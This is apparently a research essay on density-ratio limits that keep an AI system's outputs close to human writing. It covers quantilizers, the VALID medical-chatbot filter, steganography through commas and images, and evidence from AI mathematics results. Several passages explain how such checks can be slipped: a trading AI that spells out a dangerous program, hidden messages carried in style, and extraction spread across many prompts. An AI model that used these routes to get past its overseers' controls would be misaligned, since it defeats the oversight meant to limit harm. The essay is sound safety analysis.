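The paper explains the need for N with an example of two texts, one on the permitted subject and one off it. The capable model gives every token in both texts a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the permitted text and 0.01 in the other. The ratio between the models is 2 per token (1 bit) on the subject and 10 per token (about 3.3 bits) off it. The table adds an allowance of k = 2 bits per token, chosen here to lie between those two values.

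| Length in tokens | Ratio, on the subject | Ratio, off the subject | Allowance at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10^10 | about 10^6 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 10^50 | about 10^30 |

A fixed limit of 1,024 would accept the off-subject text at three tokens and reject the permitted text at eleven. The growing allowance separates the two at every length, so it is a much better filter.

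Even when the limit for each text is tiny, the guarantee may not be strong for harmful texts as a whole. With one draft and k = 2, the system returns a particular ten-token text off the subject with probability at most (4 × 0.01)^10, or about 10^−14, and this limit gets smaller as the text gets longer. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, and a great many of them may be harmful. For the whole set H of harmful texts of length N, the limit is 2^(kN) · T · G(H), where the factor 2^(kN) grows with length as it does in a per-token bound.

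The paper acknowledges that nobody can add up the limits for every forbidden text, so it certifies the worst single text in a test collection. For a service that answers ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, it recommends a limit of about 10^−9. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden text would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. A thousand forbidden texts at the same limit could together appear 315 times a year.

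For the paper's medical chatbot, the filter worked best with k set to 5.35 bits per token, or 535 bits for a 100-token answer. A limit that high can still exclude text on other subjects, because the guide assigns such text an extremely low probability. It would do little to stop bad medical advice written in ordinary medical language.

Vyas and colleagues suggest another rule for long texts, which applies to shorter stretches within them. Ten pages might acceptably contain 100 words from a copyrighted work if those words are spread out, but not if they all fall within one 200-word passage. This rule makes sense for copying, where the harm is in the passage, but it offers no protection when the harm depends on how distant parts of a text fit together.

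### Separate choices that add up

Taylor gave an example of how separate choices compound. In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. People pick their numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer that draws from the best 12.5% of these choices in each game separately always names two numbers between 0.875 and 1.

People choose both numbers from that range with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. If harm occurs only when both are in that range, the quantilizer does 64 times as much harm as people, although its ratio in each game is only 8.

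If the quantilizer treats the pair as one choice, it draws from the best 12.5% of pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5. All the harmful pairs are in that group and make up one-eighth of it, so the quantilizer does harm one-eighth of the time, or 8 times as often as people do.

Choosing separately also scores higher, averaging 1.875 compared with 1.667, but it allows more harm in the worst case. Its worst-case harm is exactly that of a quantilizer with a looser limit of C = 64 on the pair, which would score slightly more, at 1.882. Over ten games, the factor of 8 becomes 8^10, or about a billion.

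The factor stays at 8 if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each game, because each game contributes at most 8 times its usual harm. Taylor warned against relying on this assumption and gave the following example.

Suppose an AI buys or sells one share of a company every minute, and the human reference is a fair coin flip. Another computer writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes, or nearly two years, it runs the file as a program. The AI can release a dangerous AI by matching its trades to that AI's code, even though people would have made each trade with probability one half. The AI makes this whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely as the reference does. Assuming that harm adds up across trades would miss this and imply that the AI is at most twice as dangerous as a coin, because it makes each trade only twice as likely.

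A quantilizer that ranks each trade separately by profit has no incentive to spell out a program. Taylor thought that separate quantilizing was usually safe, and left open whether some reasonable assumption about harm could permit it while ruling out the trader in her example. This is difficult because a per-step limit treats that trader and the separate quantilizer alike, since both stay within a factor of 2 on every trade.

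Chatbots have the same problem across conversations. Aloni Cohen showed that many prompts can extract training text even when every answer stays within k bits of random noise, for any allowance k, however small. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and 1/k. As an illustration, suppose k = 0.1 and the model answers each question about the data with a single bit that is right 53.6% of the time. A user who asks the same question 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time.

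Consensus sampling has a similar leak. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can influence each response by at most log₂(R + 1) bits. When R = 22, the limit is about 4.5 bits per response, so 1,000 responses could carry up to 4,500 bits, enough for a message of about 560 characters.

To exclude coordinated harm, a developer would have to apply the limit to everything the system ever writes, taken as one output. A 10-bit limit divided evenly among a million responses allows 0.00001 bits for each, so the system would have to imitate people almost exactly. The developer could instead use the 10 bits on a few important responses and have the system imitate people in the rest.

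### Superhuman work from human-like steps

The capability ceiling disappears over long texts in the same way. Suppose a proof takes 2,000 tokens, one slip ruins it, and a person gets each token right with probability 0.986, or about one slip every 70 tokens. The person's chance of completing the proof is 0.986^2,000, which is less than one in a trillion. A per-token bound of 0.1 bits lets the AI raise the probability of getting each token right from 0.986 to 1. If it can recognise the slips, it can write a correct proof every time using only tokens that wouldn't surprise a mathematician.

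The AI could write a working attack plan just as reliably, if the reason people almost never produce one is that small mistakes spoil it. For work like this, a per-token bound neither limits what the AI can achieve nor guarantees safety.

It does still limit sudden leaps. If a proof needs a token at a particular point that people would choose once in a billion times, the AI can choose it at most 1.07 times in a billion, whatever it does elsewhere. And if every harmful text had to contain a token that people would choose at most once in 100 million times at that point, the chance of harm over 2,000 tokens would be at most

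2,000 × 1.07 × 10^−8,

or about 2 in 100,000. This guarantee is genuine but covers very little, because most dangerous instructions consist of ordinary words in an ordinary order. So a per-token bound mainly restricts originality that arrives all at once, and does much less to restrict superhuman care and persistence.

### Comparing meanings instead of wording

A developer could stop style from using up the budget by grouping texts that have the same meaning and limiting how often the AI expresses each meaning. The seven lists with optional commas have 128 versions, all in the same group, so an AI that always chose the same version would use none of the budget. The ceiling for the AI with the house style would return to 10%. It wouldn't rise above 10%, because an insight that people almost never have is rare in any wording.

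Vyas and colleagues think a limit on the largest ratio may be too strict for some uses, so they suggest measuring the distance between texts. This distance could be based on edits or meaning, or it could ignore changes to a program that don't affect its behaviour. One of their measures allows small changes to the AI's outputs, up to some average distance, and then applies the ratio limit to the changed versions. Using an average creates the same problem as it does for KL divergence, because an average distance of 0.01 allows one output in 100 to be a full unit away from the version that passes the limit.

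The harder problem is deciding which texts mean the same thing. The harm bound applies to groups only if every text in a group is harmful or none is. If a group contains both kinds, the AI can choose a harmful text every time. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by only one character. *Shh, don't say that!* acknowledges that its small guide model probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Someone would have to decide which differences are harmless, whereas the density-ratio bound was attractive largely because it required no such judgement.

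Style can also carry a message. Seven optional commas can be included or left out in 128 ways, which is enough to encode 7 bits. Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of hidden message in images, with a program that hid a made-up 20-digit card number in pictures of ordinary scenes. Their decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures, which looked no different from pictures with nothing hidden in them. A rule that grouped pictures by what they showed would have put the two kinds together.

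Consensus sampling, which compared the exact probabilities, never returned a picture with a hidden number in trials on 30 prompts. The test was small, and it was rather easy because the program gave all its probability to its own pictures and the innocent models gave them very little. But it shows that details with no effect on meaning can reveal a harmful output.

Even with an agreed way to group texts by meaning, the developer would need to know how often people express each meaning. A model can easily compute the probability of one text, but the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of every text that expresses it. Sampling can estimate that sum only for common meanings. If an idea doesn't appear in 1,000 sampled answers, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than about one person in 300 would express it, but can't tell whether the true figure is one in 1,000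 or one in a trillion.

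## How unlikely superhuman work is among human writing

The capability ceiling restricts an AI only on tasks where people succeed very rarely. The figure of 10^−12 for the superhuman task was an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one person in 10,000 would succeed, a budget of 13.3 bits lets the AI succeed every time. If people do harm once in 100 million attempts, that budget keeps the AI's rate of harm to at most one in 10,000. At 10^−12, a budget large enough for the AI to succeed every time leaves no useful guarantee against harm.

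A superhuman text might be extremely rare in human writing for any of three reasons. It may depend on an idea that people don't have. It may be a long chain of ordinary steps, which people rarely complete without a mistake. Or it may present ordinary content in an unfamiliar form, such as strange notation.

### Form, length and ideas

An unfamiliar form produces the smallest probabilities but matters least, because it lowers p(S) only if the task requires that form. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry with an 18-page proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later translation into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, was 1.2 million lines long. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the original proof could cite but Lean's library lacked. If people had an even chance of writing each line the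 same way, the Lean text would have a probability of 2^−1,200,000. But S contains every text that proves the result, so p(S) is at least the chance that a person would write the 18 pages.

Length matters more, but its effect depends on how much time people have. The mathematician in the earlier example, who slips once every 70 tokens, makes about 28 slips in a proof of 2,000 tokens. If the mathematician rereads the proof three times and corrects 90% of the remaining slips each time, the expected number falls to 0.028, and the proof is correct about 97% of the time. The AI's ceiling will therefore be very different depending on whether a developer compares it with people writing in haste or people who check their work.

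Rereading doesn't supply missing ideas. Suppose a proof contains ten decisive choices, such as which object to study or which theorem to borrow from another field. At each one, only one mathematician in 1,000 would choose correctly, even after getting all the earlier choices right. Every other line is routine. The probability of the whole proof is about

(1/1,000)^10 = 10^−30,

and an AI would need a budget of almost 100 bits to write it every time. If eight billion people each made a billion attempts, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about one in 125 billion. Yet a reader would find only ten surprises in the proof, none of them very strange by itself.

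This calculation depends heavily on each choice staying rare even among people who made the earlier ones correctly. If, after the first choice, half of the people who have chosen correctly so far also make the next choice correctly, the probability of making them all correctly is 10^−3 × 2^−9, or about two in a million, which corresponds to only 19 bits.

People working together could still find the proof, even if a single author has only a 10^−30 probability of writing it. If they can recognise each correct choice when somebody makes it, the first person to find one can publish it, and others can start from there. Each step then takes about 1,000 attempts, so the whole proof takes about 10,000.

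An AI can search in the same way, but only if it can tell that a choice is right before the proof is complete. If it draws 7,000 continuations at each decisive point and keeps the right one, it completes the proof about 99% of the time with 70,000 draws. This takes little computation, but each selection can multiply a text's probability by up to 7,000, so the ratio for the whole proof can reach 7,000^10, or about 3 × 10^38. That is far too large for any guarantee against harm.

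### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 37th move in the second game became a famous example of a machine doing what no person would do. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, which let it estimate how likely a person was to choose any given move. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person choosing move 37 at one in 10,000, according to the professional player Fan Hui in an account published by Google Arts & Culture.

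An AI with C = 10,000 (13.3 bits) could play such a move every time, and one with C = 1,000 could play it 10% of the time. By this measure, the most celebrated superhuman move in Go was far from astronomically unlikely.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the network that made it. Fan Hui also says no experienced player would ever have chosen the move. Even with thousands of games, we can't tell whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, because most mid-game positions have never occurred before. Fan Hui credits AlphaGo with freeing human players from tradition, so the rate has probably changed since.

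Move 37 was also only one of about a hundred moves AlphaGo made in that game. Nobody has to reproduce them all to win, so p(S) should be the chance that a person wins with any sequence of moves. Playing strength gives a rough estimate of that chance.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without human games. Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it started from random play, trained only by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated the champion by 100 games to 0. That score suggests the older version would win fewer than about 3% of games, but its chance of winning each game could be one in 50 or one in a million.

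Elo ratings, which turn differences in strength into chances of winning, give a more definite answer. DeepMind's chart puts the version that beat Lee at about 3,500 and another later version, AlphaGo Master, at about 4,750. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,250 points lower wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(1,250/400)),

or about once in 1,300 games. If the older program were the reference, the ceiling would therefore allow an AI to beat Master half the time once C reached about 670. That is 9.4 bits for a whole game.

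The Elo formula is least reliable for such one-sided matches. An AI could also use the 9.4 bits well only if it already knew which lines of play would win. The older program isn't a person, although it played at least as well as the best people. Still, a large difference in strength doesn't have to mean a tiny p(S), because a weaker player occasionally plays one game very well.

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-trained network did, but the self-trained player beat it within a day of training. So the stronger player played less like a human. But prediction accuracy is an average over moves, so it doesn't show whether the difference came from many mild preferences, each adding a fraction of a bit to the game's improbability among human games, or from a few moves like move 37.

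### A known technique that nobody had pushed far enough

Mathematics is a closer comparison to the superhuman task, because a proof is a text and experts can say how surprising they find it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, hadn't known about. Since people had already written those proofs, p(S) was not especially small.

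The geometry result of May 2026 was new. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. The OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε greater than zero.

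In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof that they checked themselves, with ε at about 6 × 10^−38, followed by their separate opinions of the model's work. Erdős treated grid points as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He produced many equal distances by using more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing.

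Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, calls the result a "very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had the decisive idea of using ever larger number systems, but he found it intimidating, knew that it often fails, and didn't pursue it.

Will Sawin explains that the route looked unpromising because the most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid gives no improvement. Repeating the construction in any other fixed number system gives exactly Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that larger systems would help. A search that keeps the best-looking partial result at each step is likely to miss this route, because the first correct step brings no visible improvement.

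Bloom lists four things that had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Bloom gives no probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the four have probabilities of 1/100, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/10, each given the ones before it. Their joint probability is then one in 400,000, or 18.6 bits. If the reference consists of specialists in that theory who have already been asked to find a counterexample, only the third condition remains, with a probability of 1/20, or 4.3 bits.

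Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if somebody had assembled the experts who commented on the proof and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. If she is right, p(S) is close to 1 for that group when asked that question. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to do so. Noga Alon points out that many excellent researchers tried the problem and failed, which is evidence that p(S) was small for people who had only the original question.

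These judgments are compatible because they concern different reference distributions. A developer who writes "look for a counterexample" in the prompt has already supplied part of the discovery, and that part doesn't count as a departure from human writing under the density-ratio bound.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a measure of difficulty that is close to the ratio budget. It is based on the length of the shortest sequence of bits that gives experts enough hints to reconstruct a proof. If k bits are enough, an expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so he proposes something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hint is known. In terms of p(S), an expert who guesses the hint at random and can finish the proof from the right one succeeds with probability about 2^−k, so an AI that always succeeds would need a budget of about k bits.

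Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints this might take one bit, but he says it should count for more because experts believed the conjecture. If only one expert in 50 would seriously try to disprove it, the hint is worth 5.6 bits. Further hints point towards generalising the grid and using number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the total is fairly small, and smaller than for the human proof that had nearly settled Erdős's related distinct distances problem. He calls this wild speculation, and he doesn't expect AI to remain limited to proofs with short hints.

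Shankar says that in its written reasoning, the model quickly went through a vast range of ideas, most of them aimed at finding a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it reached the right one. The text therefore includes the search for an approach. If the model tries 50 approaches in one text and keeps the best, we should compare it with people who also have time to try 50 approaches, not with people's first ideas.

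### Repeated attempts at unsolved problems

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often an AI succeeds. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao complains that companies announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of human help. He describes one controlled test, First Proof, in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems with unpublished solutions. For seven of the problems, at least one system earned a passing grade. The people who contributed the problems had already solved them, so the result doesn't show that AI can do work that people can't.

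*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 conjectures of Erdős's that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human help, and had to write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five.

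| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | How the solution works |
|---|---|---|
| 1: how tightly can whole numbers be packed if all their subsets have different sums? | 2 of 4 | Constructs special matrices to build a counterexample |
| 74: can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | 6 of 6 | An elementary argument shows that three colours can be enough |
| 126: how many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | 4 of 4 | Three apparently different elementary proofs |
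| 548: how many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | 1 of 3 | A short counting argument |
| 571: how fast can the number of links grow if a network must avoid a given pattern? | 1 of 3 | Probably the hardest of the five, with its relation to earlier work still unclear |

Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. Lean's checker confirmed the five solutions, but mathematicians had not yet fully worked through them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone missed.

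Problem 548 is the clearest case of an improbable idea. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1962, and Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, so its length can't explain why they missed it. Even here, human failure gives only a weak estimate of p(S). If people had made 3,000 serious, independent attempts and all had failed, that would suggest p(S) was below about one in 1,000. An AI that succeeds one time in three would then need C to be at least about 330, or 8.4 bits. The true requirement could be 10 bits or 50, and we can't tell which from the problem's history.

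The cost of the solutions narrows the possibilities a little. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that solutions to ten other problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. These sums could not buy the 690 billion drafts that best-of-n needs for even odds of success when p(S) is 10^−12. So either people would write these proofs much more often than once in 10^12 drafts, or the model has learned to write them much more often than people do, or it can recognise progress along the way. A density-ratio bound would limit what the model can achieve only slightly in the first case, but severely in the other two.

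By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most took about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. If each family answers one problem and the proofs are correct, the model solved about 9% of the problems.

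Only part of this work had been independently checked. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have computer-checkable versions. A Lean proof rules out almost any logical error, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts three withdrawn manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

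Some researchers found earlier proofs of results in the collection, which makes those results rediscoveries, like GPT-5's. Others found the writing hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one paper "straight into the bin". Tao says AI proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. An unreadable proof may look alien when only its form is unusual, so readers can't judge how strange the ideas are until somebody rewrites it.

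The most praised result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Earlier work had excluded zeros from a region that gets thinner further up, and the new manuscript claims to exclude them from a strip of constant width. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said a person who proved this would win a Fields Medal at once. His remark is about the result's importance and doesn't show whether the method was foreign to human mathematics or combined known techniques in a way nobody had managed before. This result also didn't follow OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited the manuscript.

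*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test, proposed by Peter Sarnak, that would help separate these possibilities. An AI would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture using only its elementary formulation, with no outside data or theory. The conjecture is a deep statement in number theory that mathematicians have already proved, and to succeed, the AI would have to reinvent ideas that took people decades to develop. Solving open problems with the whole literature available doesn't show that ability, and Tao points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people built over centuries.

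The proofs that mathematicians have examined closely so far look more like unusual combinations of known ideas than like alien thought, but such combinations can still be improbable. In the ten-choices example, every choice was one that some mathematician would make, and the whole proof still had a probability of 10^−30.

### Does reward training find what the base model would not?

A developer can measure how often a language model writes a particular proof, but not how often mathematicians would. Reward training usually starts with a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. The model attempts many problems, and training increases the probability of attempts that earn a reward. If a correct answer never appears among the attempts, there is nothing to reward. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training reaches new solutions or mostly makes the base model's rare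 successes common.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with reward-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers to it was correct. The trained models solved more problems when each model gave one answer per problem, but the base models usually caught up and then overtook them when each gave tens or hundreds.

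These counts translate into values of C. If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p, raising that probability to 90% requires a C of at least 0.9/p.

| Correct answers from the base model | Estimate of p | Smallest C for 90% success | Ratio budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 on average | 0.125 | 7.2 | 2.8 bits |
| 1 in 256 on average | 0.0039 | 230 | 7.8 bits |
| 1 in 1,024 on average | 0.00098 | 922 | 9.8 bits |
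| None in 1,024 | probably below 0.0029 | probably above 308 | probably above 8.3 bits |

If reward training only amplifies answers that a base model would find within about 1,000 samples, a budget of 10 bits could allow nearly all of its benefit. The complete failure in the last row proves little, since it is consistent with any larger C. The conversion also has to be done separately for each problem. A model that always solves half of a test and never solves the other half scores 50% with any number of samples, and no finite C would help it solve the rest.

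In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many samples they drew. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. They penalised KL divergence from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a newer version of the model being trained, so the penalty didn't keep the final model close to the original.

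*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Training only on a model's own samples can't reward an answer that has zero probability, and is unlikely to find one whose probability is tiny. In the paper's experiments, reward training let sampling find some new correct answers, but usually made it miss more that it had found before, because the model concentrated on solutions that were already likely.

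Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show how much a base model can improve without any reward. Their method raises the probability of each complete text to a power and rescales the results. With a power of 4, a text twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised one model's first-attempt success rate from about half to about three-quarters, close to what reward training achieved. A 1.5-fold increase in the average success rate requires C to be at least 1.5, or 0.6 bits, although some individual problems may need much more.

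The same method would be useless for the ten-choices proof, because it makes likely texts more likely and a text with probability 10^−30 even rarer. This is a good reason not to extend results from school-style problems to discoveries. People had already solved the problems in these experiments, and the models were small by the standards of 2026. Outsiders couldn't make the same comparison for the proofs in OpenAI's October release, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor its prompts.

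A base model's probabilities also differ from those of human authors, and they can be too low or too high. A mathematician may work on a proof for a year and discard a hundred drafts before publishing the last one. A base model that has to write the finished proof straight after the question may give it a far lower probability than that mathematician would. But a base model that has read most of the published literature may easily combine two fields when hardly anyone alive knows both. A proof that combines them might appear once in 1,000 samples from the model and once in a billion attempts by people. If a developer used the model as the reference, a budget of 10 bits would allow the AI to write that proof every time, which is a billion times as often as people do.

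## What the limit has cost in systems that enforce it

A working system has to use a model as its reference, so any measured loss in performance from the limit includes the effect of that model's mistakes. The most detailed measurements come from a medical chatbot whose reference was a small model trained only on medical text.

### A filter for medical answers

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* uses the name VALID for its procedure for keeping a chatbot on one subject. A capable general model writes the answers, and a much smaller guide model supplies the reference probabilities. The developer chooses an allowance of k bits per token and a maximum number of drafts, T. Each request then goes through these steps:

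1. The general model writes a draft.
2. The system divides the general model's probability for the draft by the guide's, takes the base-2 logarithm, and divides that by the number of tokens.
3. If the result is at most k, the system sends the draft to the user.
4. If the result is more than k, the system discards the draft and the general model writes another.
5. After T rejections, the system declines to answer.

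These steps ensure that the probability of returning a text y of N tokens is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y), the limit stated earlier. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never returns it. If y passes, the general model writes it with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on each try, and there are at most T tries.

The guide does not receive the prompt, so this limit is the same for every prompt, including an attacker's. In the paper's example, a user tells the chatbot to repeat "The cow drinks milk." This makes the general model very likely to write the sentence, which raises the ratio and can cause the filter to reject the sentence. To get a forbidden text through, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the general model unlikely to write it.

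Because the guide ignores the prompt, it gives the answer "once a year" the same probability whether the question is about filing taxes or showering, even though that answer is sensible only for taxes.

The medical chatbot's general model was Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The guide had 184 million parameters and learned from about 200,000 questions and answers in PubMedQA, a medical research dataset. Answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography, were the examples of forbidden text. A certificate of 10^−5 means that the chatbot would give each of those answers with probability at most 10^−5, whatever the prompt.

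Without a filter, the general model answered 73.4% of the PubMedQA test questions correctly. With the filter, the score fell to 66.7% at a certificate of 10^−5, or about 9% fewer correct answers, and to 47.7% at a certificate of 10^−10, or about 35% fewer.

These scores combine two tests. Each question comes with a passage, a correct label ("yes", "no" or "maybe") and a longer written answer. A question counts as correct only if the unfiltered general model picks the right label and the filter accepts the written answer supplied with the question. The score therefore measures how often the filter would block a good answer that someone else wrote. The chatbot's own answers might pass more often, because the guide was also trained on the general model's answers.

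The stricter certificate had such a large downside partly because the allowance grows with length. Tightening the certificate from 10^−5 to 10^−10 removes 16.6 bits from the allowance for the forbidden answer that is hardest to exclude. If that answer has 15 tokens, k must fall by 1.1 bits per token, which lowers the allowance for a 100-token medical answer by about 111 bits. The forbidden answers in the test were mostly shorter than the medical ones, so a rule strict enough for them was much stricter on long medical answers.

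Both certificates apply to each forbidden answer separately, so neither limits the total probability that the chatbot gives a forbidden answer.

VALID also rejects more good answers than its theorem requires. Suppose the general model writes a particular good answer 50% of the time, but the limit allows the system to return it only 40% of the time. VALID rejects the answer every time. A filter that accepted it four times out of five would return it 40% of the time with the same guarantee. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* suggests trying a rule of this kind, which Vyas and colleagues had already described.

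Allowing five drafts instead of one cut the number of medical requests the filter wrongly refused by about half when k was above 2, while making the limit on each forbidden text only five times looser. If every request had the same independent 15% chance of rejection on each draft, five drafts would have reduced refusals to less than one in 10,000. The much smaller improvement suggests that the filter keeps rejecting answers to the same questions, because the guide gives low probabilities to almost any good answer to them.

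The results were much worse on a second test, made up of exam questions in medicine and related sciences. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10^−10. At a looser setting, the score reached 65%. The guide had been trained on answers about medical research, and it often classified short exam answers as text on another subject. The paper suggests that training the guide on similar questions would help.

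The filter rejected these exam answers because the guide was a poor estimate of what medically trained people write. A medical student could write most of them, so being superhuman wasn't the reason. The allowance per token was also far too loose to test the capability ceiling. Even k = 1 allows a 100-token answer to be 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as it is under the guide. These experiments therefore measure what a chatbot loses when it is kept on one subject, not how much superhuman work a strict whole-output bound would prevent.

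The results do show that a weak reference needn't reduce a system to its own level. In a toy list-sorting task, a small model of the guide's type wrote valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. The guide only has to recognise permitted text well enough to let the general model's good answers through.

VALID adapts a method that Vyas and colleagues developed for copyright protection. They split the training data into two parts and train a separate model on each. If a protected work appears in only one part, the other model was not trained on it and can serve as the safe reference for it. The final system keeps its output close to that of both models. In experiments with text and images, Vyas and colleagues found no significant loss of quality, and they say quality may improve in some cases.

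The small loss is unsurprising. The two reference models shared no training data, but each was trained on part of the same collection, so each could probably do most of what the final system needed to do. The medical guide, by contrast, was far smaller than the model it restricted and was trained on a much narrower range of text.

### When staying close improves play

The loss in performance is easier to see in games, because the score directly measures how well a program plays. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues started with models that imitate people's moves and added search, which looks ahead at what might happen after each move.

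Their programs have no fixed limit on how far they can depart from human play. Instead, they pay a penalty for departing from it. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, the program maximises

expected score − λ · KL(q ‖ p),

where q gives the program's probability for each move, p gives the imitation model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a very large λ the program copies the imitation model, and with λ = 0 it considers only the score. The search in chess and Go has a similar effect, although it averages the log ratio over the imitation model's moves instead of the program's.

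In chess, a model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%. In Go, search improved the prediction of professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also beat the plain imitation models in more than 85% of games, so search made them both stronger and more human-like.

This is possible because the imitation models were weaker than the people they copied. People look ahead before they move, but an imitation model picks a move immediately. Adding search makes the program play less like the imitation model and more like people. A limit that counts every departure from a model as a departure from people can therefore stop a system from doing things that people ordinarily do well.

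Jacob and colleagues compared their chess and Go programs with imitation models and did not play them against people, so their results don't show that a program can stay near human play at the highest level without losing strength. Programs that learn without human games already beat the best people at both games, and a program that must play like a good amateur loses that advantage.

Diplomacy is different because a player needs help from others. Seven players each control a European power and all submit their moves at the same time. In the version that Jacob and colleagues used, players can't send messages. If all seven play equally well, each scores 14.3% on average.

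The program's choices depend heavily on λ. Once the search has settled, the program's probability for a move is proportional to the human probability multiplied by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one has an expected score 0.01 (one percentage point) higher. The program plays the better move about 1.1 times as often as the other when λ = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when λ = 0.001.

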